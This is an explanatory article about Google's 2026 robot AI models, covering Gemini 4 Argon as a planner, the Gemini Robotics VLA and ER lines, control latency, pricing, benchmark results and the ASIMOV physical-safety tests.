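# Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini Robotics: general and specialized AI models in Google's 2026 robotics work

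## Google's robot models and its general model

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of models that take in text, images, video and sound and reply mostly in text. Many people know Gemini as a chatbot, but engineers can also connect it to a robot's cameras and motors. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its general flagship model, on October 13, 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published the same day, gives examples of Argon operating a four-legged robot and a small robotic arm. Google also makes models only for robots, under the name Gemini Robotics, and announced a new one four weeks after Argon came out.

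Controlling a robot requires decisions at very different speeds, and a model that is fast enough for one kind of decision can be far too slow for another. A general model may therefore be able to handle some of these decisions but not others, which would help explain why Google still builds robot models.

### Three levels of control

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025), Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, describes a robot that was given the request "Sort my laundry by color." The robot had to put white clothes in a white bin and everything else in a black one.

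At the top level, a model called a planner decides which step comes next and calls other systems to carry it out. Here it works out what sorting by color means, picks the red sweater as the next item and the black bin as its destination, and afterwards checks that the sweater landed there. It has to make a new decision every few seconds, and the whole basket may take several minutes. A large model in a distant data center can do the planning because the sweater stays where it is, so a short wait does little harm. In mid-October 2026, ModelIndex.ai measured 2.22 seconds between a request to Argon and the first piece of the reply, with the rest following at about 105 tokens (word fragments) a second (*Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). With that delay and speed, a hundred-token instruction is complete in a little over three seconds.

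One level down, the system chooses movements, such as where the gripper comes in, which fold it pinches, and how high it lifts before swinging toward the bin. Parada mentions a robot first moving a sweater closer to make it easier to pick up. Cloth shifts as soon as fingers touch it, so a robot at this level typically needs ten to fifty movement commands a second and a continuous supply of new camera images. A delay of 2.22 seconds would be far too long, because a hand moving at half a meter a second would travel more than a meter before the first correction arrived.

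At the lowest level, controllers drive the joints. Each joint has a motor and an angle sensor, and a small program compares the target angle with the measured one and adjusts the motor's current, typically several hundred to a thousand times a second. On a humanoid, software at this level also keeps the body upright while the arm lifts. Only the sweater's weight affects this software. Large models usually aren't used for this work. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's technical summary of a model that does choose movements, recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance.

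Each level is a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. Engineers measure its rate in hertz, or cycles per second. A planner that looks at the basket every two seconds runs at 0.5 hertz, while a fast joint controller runs at 1,000 hertz, which is 2,000 times as fast.

The levels are less separate than this description suggests. The model that chose movements in Parada's laundry example also did some of the planner's work, since it could write out its reasoning in words before acting and break a long task into shorter pieces by itself. Planners also have limited time. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which presented Google's newest planner for robots, Hansen and Xu (2026) wrote that accurate spatial reasoning is not enough and that a robot's decisions must keep pace with the physical world.

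### Two routes from words to movement

Google's robot models come in two types, and they correspond roughly to the top and middle levels.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movement commands. Given a view of the basket and the words "put the red sweater in the black bin," it returns a stream of numbers that control the arm and gripper. The on-device VLA also receives proprioception, which is numerical data on the position of the robot's own body. Roboticists use the word policy for any rule or trained network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, so a VLA is a policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language.

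An embodied reasoning (ER) model interprets a physical scene, plans the steps of a task and checks progress. It outputs text and leaves the movement to another system. In the arrangement Parada described in 2025, the ER model sends the VLA one plain-language instruction for each step, and the VLA turns it into motion. The ER model can also call digital tools. For example, if it is asked to sort rubbish by the local rules, it can look them up with Google Search before the robot starts sorting.

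Argon, like an ER model, puts out text, which a robot arm cannot execute directly. It needs what engineers call a harness, the software around a model that gives it images, measurements and a set of commands it may send. Those commands are often motion primitives, ready-made movements such as "grasp at this point" that the model can request without specifying how each joint moves. In one of Rao's examples, Argon had to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The harness drew a two-centimeter grid over the picture from the arm's wrist camera, and Argon answered with commands to look, grasp or place at given coordinates. With the laundry, Argon would write a line telling the gripper to close on the sweater at a certain spot and angle, and conventional software would work out the path of every joint.

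Rao also had Argon build a digital twin of a pedal bin, which is a simulated copy that behaves like the real bin. Argon used the copy to practice the robot's moves before the real robot put its foot on the pedal.

Google has two ways of turning an instruction into arm movement. It can train a network to output movements directly, which makes the network a vision-language-action model (VLA), or it can leave the network unchanged and give it a set of preprogrammed movements to choose from. The second method doesn't require training the model on robot data, but the arm is limited to what those movements allow and to the speed at which the model writes its output. If a sleeve slips during a grasp, the preprogrammed movement has to handle it until Argon receives the next image.

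### Releases from March 2025 to November 2026

*Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on March 12, 2025, along with a planner named Gemini Robotics-ER. The second generation, version 1.5 of both models, followed on September 25, 2025.

In June 2025, between those two releases, *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) showed developers how to use the general Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash models in robotics, with sample prompts for tasks such as finding and labeling objects in a robot's camera feed. Rao's October 2026 publication continued this line of work with a far stronger model.

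In April 2026 Google updated only the planner, to ER 1.6. The date comes from Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review for the software company eesel AI. On July 30, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a full new generation of three models. Utomo complains about the awkward naming, because "Gemini Robotics 2" is both the family and the VLA within it. The VLA controls a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner, for tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself.

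Argon and Rao's robot examples both appeared on October 13, but Google evidently did not see Argon as a reason to stop developing VLAs. On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the next one, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning.

### General models underneath

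Google's documents describe its robot models as developed from general models rather than as separate inventions.

Meares (2025) explains in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* that the team built the first generation by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 with data from robots. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on a narrower set of examples, so that the network gets better at the new material while keeping most of its earlier abilities. The planner of that generation started from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Google took the same approach with version 1.5. Parada wrote that both the VLA and the ER model came from the core Gemini family and that the team had fine-tuned them on different datasets for their different roles.

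Utomo reported that ER 2 is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official summary of the model, confirms this and lists its training data as the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus additional ones covering embodied reasoning tasks. For the architecture and known limitations, it refers readers to the summary for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That model is based on another general model, Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

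Google built On-Device 2 from the local-device versions of Gemma, its family of open models, and technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5. Parada did not name a base model for the larger Gemini Robotics 2 VLA in her July announcement. Both of its predecessors were based on Gemini, so Gemini is by far the most likely base, but the announcement does not give the exact version.

"Specialized" here means further trained, but the extra training affects the two types differently. An ER model still takes the same inputs as a general Gemini model and still outputs text. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* advertises the model's breadth, describing it as tuned for robotics while keeping strong general abilities and answering as quickly as a Flash model. A VLA differs more from the general model it was built on because it outputs motor commands, which a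 chatbot doesn't need. A better general model would therefore probably compete with the ER line first, and with the VLA line later if at all.

ER 2 is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model from May 2026, whereas Argon belongs to the next generation, Gemini 4. If Argon does better than ER 2 on a test, the whole difference may be due to Argon being a newer and larger model, so the result is weak evidence about whether robot training helps. A fair test would compare ER 2 with plain Gemini 3.5 Flash, or Argon with a version of Argon given the same robot training as ER 2.

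### Where the models run, and who can use them

Some of the models are much easier for outsiders to access than others. The table shows their availability in early December 2026, with prices in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Runs on | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (general model) | Text, images, video, audio | Text, including code and commands | Google's servers | Developers, businesses and paying app subscribers; $4 in, $20 out |
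| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (planner) | Text, images, video, audio | Text, including calls to other systems | Google's servers | Any developer, as a preview; $2 in, $10 out (August price) |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (VLA; version 2.5 followed in November) | Camera images and instructions | Movement commands | No location given at the July launch | Early-access partners; no public price |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (VLA) | Text, images, the robot's body readings | Robot actions as numbers | The robot's own hardware | Selected testers; no public price |

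Argon has the widest access. It opened to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Consumers needed a subscription to Google's AI Pro or Ultra plan (The News International, 2026, *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). The introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google Cloud's price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, doubled both prices from December 1. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported that day that the higher rates had taken effect.

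For about seven weeks, developers paid the same price for Argon that Utomo had found for ER 2 in August. If Google hasn't changed ER 2's price since then, ER 2 now costs half as much as Argon. It costs somewhat more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it is built on, which Google Cloud lists at $1.50 and $9.

As a rough estimate for the laundry, if each call to the planner sends 2,000 tokens of pictures and text and gets 200 back, Argon costs 1.2 cents a call and ER 2 costs 0.6. Forty garments, with one call to choose each step and one to check it, would cost about 96 cents with Argon and 48 cents with ER 2. Any reasoning the model does before it answers would add to both totals, since Google bills it as output. If Argon were fast enough to choose movements as well, at twenty calls a second, it would cost around $860 an hour, so price alone would keep a model like this at the upper level.

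ER 2 is easy to obtain, but Google forbids its use in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transportation. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists an input limit of 131,072 tokens, about an eighth of its parent model's. Google also offers a streaming version for live video and audio, but Utomo found that it accepts no more than one camera image a second. That is enough to check whether the sweater is in the bin, but too slow for catching it on the way. Developers can also expect to switch versions quickly, since Google retired ER 1.5 in April 2026 and scheduled the end of ER 1.6 for August 31.

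On-Device 2 is for robots that cannot depend on a network connection. Its small size limits the range of tasks and robots it can handle well. Google DeepMind designed it for two-armed robots and lists two weaknesses: tasks unlike those in its training, and robots with many independently moving joints. A humanoid with five-fingered hands has many such joints, so it needs the larger VLA.

Anyone with a developer account can check Google's statements about Argon and ER 2, but only partners and selected testers can check those about the VLAs, the models that move the arm. Most public figures on the VLAs' performance come from Google.

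## Gemini Robotics 2 moving a humanoid

Apptronik, a company in Texas, builds Apollo 2, a full-size humanoid robot. For the launch of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, Google DeepMind gave an Apollo 2 the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. The Gemini Robotics 2 VLA controlled the robot's whole body throughout. Parada acknowledged in the announcement that the robots still need to move faster.

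### From the instruction to the bin

The instruction refers to a can, a bin and a shelf, but not to walking. The can stands on a table out of arm's reach, so the VLA first has to output steps that bring the robot close enough to reach it. Then the arm extends and the fingers close. Once the can leaves the table, its weight pulls the robot slightly forward, and the rest of the body has to compensate. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that a model that controls the whole body can adjust the robot's center of gravity to make falls less likely. At the shelves, the robot has to get low enough to reach the bottom one and keep its hand closed until the can is inside the bin.

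Google's earlier VLAs could have handled the grasp if someone had first placed the robot at the table. In longer jobs, the planner, ER 2, calls the VLA for each step, but this errand is probably short enough for the VLA to receive the instruction directly.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a VLA that could write out its reasoning before each stretch of movement. When the older Apollo was packing a bag, a typical line named the next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and then described the motion of each arm. When a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left one, the next line had the left hand pick it up. The team found that robots got further through multi-step tasks with this text than without it. The team's explanation is that the underlying Gemini model is good at language problems, such as turning "sort the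 clothes" into "move the gripper to the left", and that the short instruction is then much easier to turn into movement.

Parada wrote that Gemini Robotics 2 also reasons through its movements, but she did not show the text for the watering can.

### Chunks of movement

Each number in a VLA's output is a target for some part of the robot, such as the angle of an elbow or the opening of a gripper. A complete set of targets is one command. A large network usually can't produce commands one at a time as fast as a robot needs them, so many VLAs output a chunk, which is a short series of commands covering the next fraction of a second or so. While the robot carries out one chunk, the network can process newer camera images for the next. If Apollo's hand drifts to the left of the can's handle, the newer images show the drift and the next chunk moves the hand back.

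*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on the first generation, gives figures for this process. The VLA consisted of a large network in a data center, called the backbone, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer that produced the final commands. The backbone was a distilled version of the planner of the time, meaning a smaller network trained to imitate it. The team cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system took about 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a chunk of commands. Because each chunk held several commands, the robot could still follow 50 commands a second.

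At 50 hertz each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so the robot uses 12 or 13 commands in a quarter of a second. If it computes the next chunk while it moves, each chunk must contain at least that many commands, or the arm will run out and stall. A hand moving at half a meter a second covers about 12 centimeters in a quarter of a second, compared with more than a meter during Argon's delay. The shorter delay lets the robot correct a reach partway through, but it is still too long for catching a dropped can, which falls about 30 centimeters in that time.

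The delay also means that each chunk is based on a slightly old picture. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a robot can either wait for every new answer from the cloud and get fewer commands a second, or keep moving and act on a scene that may have changed. Google's on-robot decoder was meant to compensate for some of this delay.

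The network learned which movements to output mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Over 12 months, the team recorded thousands of hours of it on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots, which have two arms and work at a table. Each recording pairs camera images with the arm movements the operator commanded, and training adjusts the network until it outputs similar movements for similar images. The team also included web documents, code, pictures and video in the training data so that the network would keep Gemini's general knowledge, such as what a watering can looks like.

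### What Google has published about version 2

These delay and rate figures are for a 2025 model that moved arms. Parada's July announcement doesn't give the version 2 VLA's architecture, control rate or delay, or mention whether it still has a backbone in the cloud. Google DeepMind published model cards (short technical summaries) for ER 2 and On-Device 2 on launch day, but apparently none for the larger VLA.

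Google's phrase for the new model, "from feet to fingertips," does not make clear whether the VLA sets a target for every leg joint itself or tells a separate walking controller where to go and how far to crouch. Balance needs corrections hundreds of times a second, so a faster, lower-level controller probably does at least some of this work.

Google has been more open about performance. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected the results from the company's charts. A single checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) ran every robot in the charts: Apollo 2 with two different makes of hand, and the Franka Duo, a pair of industrial arms with two-fingered grippers. Utomo looked for similar figures from Physical Intelligence, Figure, Tesla and Unitree, and found that only Google gave absolute success rates for individual tasks on its launch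 page.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands (22 joints each) | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
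| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The watering can stood on a table, and Apollo failed to pick things up from a table in almost a third of attempts. Google gives no separate figure for placing an object. If placing succeeds about as often as picking up, and independently of it, an errand like the one in the video would succeed a little under half the time.

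Google's charts don't seem to include the number of attempts, but all five success rates for the 22-joint hand are multiples of four percent, which is what 25 attempts per task would produce. In that case, the four weak tasks had 8, 9, 10 and 11 successes, and their order isn't meaningful because one lucky grasp would change it. The gap between the two light-bulb tasks, 23 successes against 9, is far too large to be luck.

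### Why the weak tasks are hard

The two light-bulb tasks use the same hand and the same kind of object, but screwing a bulb in takes more precision than unscrewing it. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, and the socket guides it as it turns. The fingers can slip or turn too far without much harm, because any turn in the right direction loosens the bulb. To screw one in, the robot must first find the start of the thread, which the bulb may hide from the cameras. It must then keep the bulb straight while repeatedly turning and regripping it, and a small tilt at any point can jam the thread. Utomo similarly attributes the gap between the tasks to the difficulty of holding an alignment while applying a twisting force. Google's product page for Gemini Robotics 2 nevertheless gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the model's dexterity.

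Bags are difficult partly because plastic film changes shape whenever a finger touches it, so the robot has to handle a slightly different shape each time. Sealing a ziplock bag means pressing two thin ridges together along their whole length, and it is easier to feel whether a stretch is sealed than to see it. Parada describes the VLA's input as vision and language and does not mention touch. If the model has no touch sensing, it has to judge the pressure of each pinch from images. Using a dustpan requires keeping its edge flat against a surface, and a small error in the wrist leaves a gap that dirt can slip through.

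Picking up an object from the floor is a hard whole-body task, with two problems that an arm bolted to a table doesn't have. Apollo has to crouch or bend deeply, which moves its weight toward the edge of its feet, and its arms and knees may block the cameras' view of the object.

The gripper results are better than most of the hand results. Utomo concludes that the extra joints made fine work worse, but the two sets of results come from different tasks on different robots. Google didn't test the gripper on ziplock bags or the hand on precise insertion, and the hand's 92% at unscrewing is higher than any of the gripper's figures. Utomo's conclusion is still plausible, because a two-fingered gripper needs only one number for its opening, while each SharpaWave hand has 22 joints to set, and operators find it harder to record good demonstrations with the hand. A fair comparison would test both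 on the same tasks with the same arms.

More training on a particular task might also help a lot. The first Gemini Robotics could not reliably thread a shoelace when it learned that task along with thousands of others. In *Gemini Robotics*, the team fine-tuned separate copies of the model on six long tasks, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations for each. These copies succeeded 79% of the time on average. One of them packed a lunch box, which included sliding bread into a plastic bag and zipping it shut, in all 20 attempts. Copies trained only on the demonstrations for their own task, without the broad robot training first, never succeeded. Google's July figures come from one shared checkpoint, so they probably understate how well a version fine-tuned for light bulbs would do.

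Dexterity had also not improved for a while. In its 2025 report on version 1.5, the Gemini Robotics Team wrote that the new VLA was more general than its predecessor but no more dexterous, and it proposed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as a possible remedy. Some commenters on the July launch took the 36% as evidence that VLAs are the wrong approach, but Google's page for version 2.5, the November successor, advertises human-level dexterity with hands of the same complexity.

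### Motion transfer between robots

A command for one robot usually doesn't work on another. Bending the elbow by 30 degrees puts the hand in a different place if the arm is longer, and a gripper has no thumb to move. The team trained the first Gemini Robotics model on ALOHA 2, then had to fine-tune it with new data for a two-armed Franka and again for Apollo.

Version 1.5 introduced a training method called motion transfer, which lets one network learn from several kinds of robot at once and apply skills learned on one to another. The same checkpoint controlled ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo's upper body without extra training for any of them. The Gemini Robotics Team describes a new architecture and training recipe that aligns the different bodies and picks out what their movements have in common, but it doesn't give enough detail for another laboratory to copy the method.

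The team compared a model trained on one robot's data, a model trained on data from all three robots, and a model trained on all the data with motion transfer. It then tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers alternated between the models on the same physical robot. They gave partial credit for progress. In one wardrobe task, a robot earned half a point for grasping a bottle and a full point for putting it on the right shelf.

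The models that had learned from one robot did poorly, as one would expect. For the others, the benefit depended on how much data each robot already had:

- ALOHA had a large dataset of its own. Adding the other robots' data seemed to do little until the team also used motion transfer.
- The Franka arms had a moderate amount. The extra data helped, and motion transfer increased the gain.
- Apollo had very little. It gained the most from the other robots' data, but motion transfer itself made less difference.

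The team suggests that the method works less well when the bodies are very different, such as a humanoid and a pair of table-mounted arms. Demonstrations from other robots can teach Apollo something about gripping the watering can's handle, but neither ALOHA nor the Franka arms can walk or crouch, so Google must have got the leg movements from another source, perhaps simulation or recordings of humanoids. Parada does not explain where they came from.

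### Adapting to a new robot without a network

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the smaller VLA that runs on the robot, uses motion transfer to adapt to new robots. According to Parada, it can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind showed it on robots from Dexmate and Trossen and on the SO101, an inexpensive open-source arm. These robots differ considerably in shape, sensors and number of joints.

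An adapted robot can still be unreliable. Google DeepMind measured success rates on two of these robots as it increased the amount of training data per task. On the SO101, On-Device 2 rose from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most, while the first On-Device model, from 2025, rose from zero to 6.7%. On the Dexmate robot, the new model rose from 24.4% to 75.6% and the old one from 13.3% to 33.3%. The new model is a large improvement, but even on the Dexmate with the most data, it failed about one attempt in four.

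For comparison, the first full-size Gemini Robotics learned seven out of eight new tasks to above 70% success with at most 100 demonstrations per task, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record. It had already trained for thousands of hours on the robot used, ALOHA 2, whereas On-Device 2 has to learn a new body as well as a new task. Because the training time in the model card is per task, a workshop that wants its robot to do ten jobs will probably need to record more than one afternoon's worth of examples.

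Running the model on the robot removes the delay of sending images to a data center and waiting for the answer, and it keeps the robot working when the connection fails. In the first-generation design, a robot that lost its connection to the backbone could only finish its current chunk, most likely less than a second of movement. An arm above a table can stop and wait for the connection to return, but a humanoid in the middle of a step would first need its onboard controllers to bring it to a stable stance. Farms, basements and factory halls full of metal often have poor reception, and a household may prefer that camera images of its rooms stay on the robot.

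The drawback is that the network has to fit on a computer the robot can carry and power. Google DeepMind describes On-Device 2 as competitive with its larger VLAs on tasks similar to those in its training, but says whole-body control is outside the model's scope. An Apollo running On-Device 2 might be able to lift the watering can off the table, but it would need another system to control its walk to the shelves.

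## Gemini Robotics ER 2 and Argon as planners

Gemini Robotics ER 2 and Argon can both serve as planners, because a planner only needs to output text. Google has used both to operate Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Argon used Spot to throw away soda cans, while ER 2 used it for the simpler task of bringing someone a snack. Because the tasks were different, the demonstrations can't show which model plans better. That comparison depends mostly on test scores, and Google has published far more of them for ER 2.

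### Fetching popcorn with Spot

In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, someone asks for a snack in ordinary language and Spot fetches popcorn. Spot already has software for walking and moving its arm. ER 2 decides when to use that software and calls it through Spot's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside programs can send to the robot. On a robot without such software, ER 2 would call a VLA instead.

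Developers can build this kind of system with the streaming version of ER 2, which Google's *Robotics with streaming* recommends for robots that need fast feedback. In the procedure given in the guide's Chinese edition, *支持流式传输的机器人*, the developer declares each action the robot can perform as a tool, with a name, a description and the details it requires. Camera images, sound and text then stream to the model over a connection that stays open for the whole task. The model sends a tool call for each action it chooses. The developer's program runs the matching function on the robot and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action.

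For the popcorn errand, a developer might declare functions for walking to a place, picking something up and letting it go. ER 2 gets the request and a view of the room, and calls the walking function with the snack shelf as the destination. When Spot gets there, the program reports the arrival. ER 2 searches the new images for the popcorn and calls the function for picking it up. If the bag slips out of the gripper, ER 2 can repeat that call without restarting the errand. Once the person has the popcorn, ER 2 stops calling functions.

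Google requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking," which makes the model wait for the robot to finish before it chooses the next step. Otherwise, ER 2 might request a grasp while Spot is still walking. But if the walk to the shelf is a single twenty-second function, ER 2 probably can't choose a new destination until Spot arrives. Shorter functions would give ER 2 more chances to change its plan, but each one adds another call to the model.

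The result the robot returns can also be wrong. A program may report a successful grasp because the gripper closed, even if it caught nothing. Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Developer Guide* warns against assuming that a command worked. It advises developers to run Google's sample code without a robot first, and to connect a real robot only after a mock one has passed tests that include failure cases.

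Boston Dynamics had already tried a similar arrangement with ER 1.5. Its *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon. The team wrote a software layer between the model and Spot's API, then described the job in conversational language instead of defining every step in formal code, as programmers normally would.

ER 2 added the ability to coordinate several robots, which can report their progress and hand over parts of a job through a shared session. Google showed this with Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo.

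### Knowing when a step is finished

Hansen and Xu say that knowing when a task is done is one of the hardest problems in robotics. If ER 2 decides too early that Spot has the popcorn, Spot leaves without it, and if ER 2 decides too late, Spot stands idle at the shelf.

One of Google's tests for this ability is progress classification, in which the model sorts each frame of a video into one of five levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

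Many of those errors might not matter to a robot. If a task is 39% complete and the model puts it in the 40–60% level, the answer counts as wrong, but the robot should keep working either way. Declaring a half-tied trash bag finished is much worse, but both mistakes count equally in the accuracy score.

Moment finding tests whether a model can find the video frame where something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its chosen frames were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 came close to much larger models while running four times as fast and using a fraction of the computing power.

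The 0.96 seconds is a timing error, not a response time, and Google measured it on video rather than on a robot that was pouring, as The Gadgeteer explains. If a 250-milliliter cup fills in five seconds, stopping 0.96 seconds late would spill almost a fifth of a cup. On a live stream limited to one image a second, ER 2 might also wait up to a second for the first image of the full cup. That precision is good enough for moving on to the next step of an errand, but pouring needs a faster system to stop the flow.

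Utomo collected the scores from Google's charts, which include two general models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In success detection, the model looks at a still image, or a video that may contain a spill or slip, and judges whether the robot completed its task. Instrument reading covers ten types of instrument, including dials, rulers and thermometers. ERQA, in the last row, is a set of questions about physical scenes.

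| Test | ER 2 | ER 1.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress classification | 57.4% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Success detection, video | 82.4% | 76.0% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Success detection, image | 87.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| Instrument reading | 65.7% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| ERQA | 78.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 67.2% | 43.2% |

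These scores offer some evidence that robot training helps a planner. The comparison omits ER 2's base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but includes the next general version, Gemini 3.6 Flash. ER 2 beats Gemini 3.6 Flash on every test, and by more than 13 points on progress classification and instrument reading. Unless Gemini 3.6 Flash is worse at these tasks than 3.5 Flash, the robot training probably accounts for most of that lead.

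A lead like this may not last long. Google released ER 1.6 in April 2026, and by the end of July the general model Gemini 3.6 Flash scored within 1.2 points of it on all five tests.

### Replacing the VLA with a person

When a robot fails at a task, the planner may have given the wrong instruction, or the VLA may have dropped the object. To tell these failures apart, Google tested the same planner with three ways of carrying out its instructions: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person controlling the robot remotely.

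| Who or what carried out the steps | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, by teleoperation | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

If these figures are the share of tasks completed, ER 2 failed 26% of the time when a person controlled the robot. People seldom drop or mishandle ordinary objects, so most of those failures probably came from planning errors, such as putting a step in the wrong order or marking a task as finished too soon. With the real VLA, the failure rate rose to 40%. The switch to the VLA mainly caused that 14-point increase, so planning seems to have caused more failures than movement did.

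Another reason Utomo gives for the 14-point gap is that a person fills in whatever an instruction leaves out. Suppose an instruction from ER 2 refers to "the cup" when there are two on the table. An operator may guess the right one from context, while a VLA picks up the wrong one. The vague instruction is a planning error, but it shows up only when the VLA is in control, so planning may cause more than 26% of the failures. But operators still have to work through the robot's cameras and grippers, and some of their failures must be errors in carrying out the instruction.

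With ER 2 as the planner, the VLA completed about 81% as many tasks as the person did (60.0 divided by 74.0), which gives a rough estimate of the VLA's own reliability. With ER 1.6, it completed 76% as many. If Google used the same VLA both times, ER 2 may have been better at detecting failed movements and having the VLA retry them, though the five-point difference could also be due to chance.

The VLA did worse in simulation than on a real robot, most likely because simulated images and contacts differ from those in its training data. A developer who tests ER 2 only in simulation could therefore underestimate it.

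ER 2 would reach only about 74% on these tasks even with a VLA that moved the robot as well as a person. A better planner could raise that limit, but Google doesn't appear to have published results for Argon on this test.

### Argon's score on ERQA

Google has published results for both models on Embodied Reasoning Question Answering (ERQA), which *Gemini Robotics* introduced in 2025. The benchmark has 400 multiple-choice questions about images of physical scenes. A question might show a gripper holding a soda can near some wooden steps, with a line drawn across the picture. The model has to choose whether the can will end up on a step, in front of the steps or somewhere above them if the gripper follows the line. To answer, it must work out from a flat image how far away the steps are and whether the line ends on one of them.

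Argon scored 87% (348 of 400 questions), according to Rao, and ER 2 scored 78.5% (314 of 400). The 34-question gap is too large to be due to chance. Rao writes that Argon used "pure reasoning," which presumably means it had no tools such as code for measuring the picture.

ERQA covers only part of a planner's work. No robot moves during the test, and response time doesn't affect the score. The test also doesn't measure whether the model can detect a failed grasp and decide whether to try again.

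GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that ERQA also predicts those other skills poorly. The model came last on ERQA by a wide margin but second only to ER 2 on progress classification and instrument reading. Its ERQA score is so low that the test settings may be partly responsible. Even so, Argon's 87% on ERQA is weak evidence of how well it would follow a task on live video. Rao lists progress estimation among Argon's uses, but for labeling recordings afterward, when a delay of several seconds makes no difference.

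### Refusing dangerous instructions

A planner decides which instructions reach the robot's motors, so it can prevent some accidents. Google DeepMind tests this ability with a series of benchmarks named ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes an earlier benchmark in the series, which tested how well models understand common-sense facts about physical safety. A model should know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift and that a child shouldn't get a hot cup of coffee.

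ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with ER 2, tests whether a planner acts on such knowledge when it has tools to call. Parada writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The planner would have to recognize that the robot can't lift the heavy box before telling the VLA to try. If a request could refer to either of two similar boxes, the planner should ask which one. Google made the dataset public and put the results in a separate safety report.

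The launch charts include two other safety tests. ER 2 followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time and scored 93.0% at detecting people within one meter. ER 1.6 scored 47.2% and 51.1% on the same tests, well below the general models in the comparison. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not build for robots, scored 95.9% and 77.1%. Robot training evidently hadn't made ER 1.6 safe, and Google seems to have corrected this in ER 2.

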